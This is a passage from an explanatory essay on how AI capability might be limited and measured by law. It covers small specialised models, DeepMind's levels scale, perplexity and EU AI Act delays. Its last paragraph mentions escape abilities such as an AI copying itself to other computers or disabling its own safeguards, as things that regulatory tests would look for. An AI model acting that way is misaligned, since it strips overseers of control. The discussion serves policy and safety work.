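Small, specialised systems might preserve many of the benefits. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, favours many small models that each do one job, such as improving AI in Taiwanese, Hakka or Indigenous languages. Tang thinks such models are unlikely to become broadly capable enough to design a dangerous virus by accident. Tang is wary of official limits on capability, which can make developers a target for state power. But people can link small models together, and a regulator would then have to judge the combination as well as each model.

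An article on Chinese AI law, *中國人工智能立法*, offers another way to reduce the drawbacks of limiting AI. It opposes early, strict and general regulation and proposes matching a system's power to its understanding and to the task. Under that rule, a powerful but unreliable system might be allowed to search for new medicines, where people check every result, but not to run a power grid.

### Measurement

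A legal limit needs a measure, and one candidate is a scale from Google DeepMind, which Yang and colleagues describe. Its six levels run from no AI through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and it covers both performance and generality. Generality matters because a Go program can be superhuman without threatening anyone. The scale rates autonomy separately, from a tool that people direct to an agent that acts for itself. A law might ban systems that are superhuman across most tasks, or allow them only as tools, but someone would first have to choose the tasks and decide how to score them.

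Another candidate is a single number called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces, called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. At one in five it would be 5, so a lower number means better prediction. The measure has some appeal because prediction draws on many abilities. For example, following a proof helps in predicting its next line.

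A limit on perplexity would be easy to get round, though, because a model's capability depends on more than how well it predicts text. The limit could lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. This can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its text prediction, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while building more powerful systems.

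Perplexity also ignores access. The agent in the earlier example has the same score whether or not it can use its owner's bank account.

Turning a law on AI into workable tests can take a long time. Yang and colleagues note that technical standards for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act missed their deadline. The EU has since postponed the duties that depend on them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

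A law that aims only to prevent the worst might not need to measure intelligence as a whole. It could require tests for particular abilities that would let a machine escape control, such as copying itself to other computers or disabling its own safeguards, and forbid the release of machines that have them. Laboratories could begin such tests without agreeing on what intelligence is, but they could miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.
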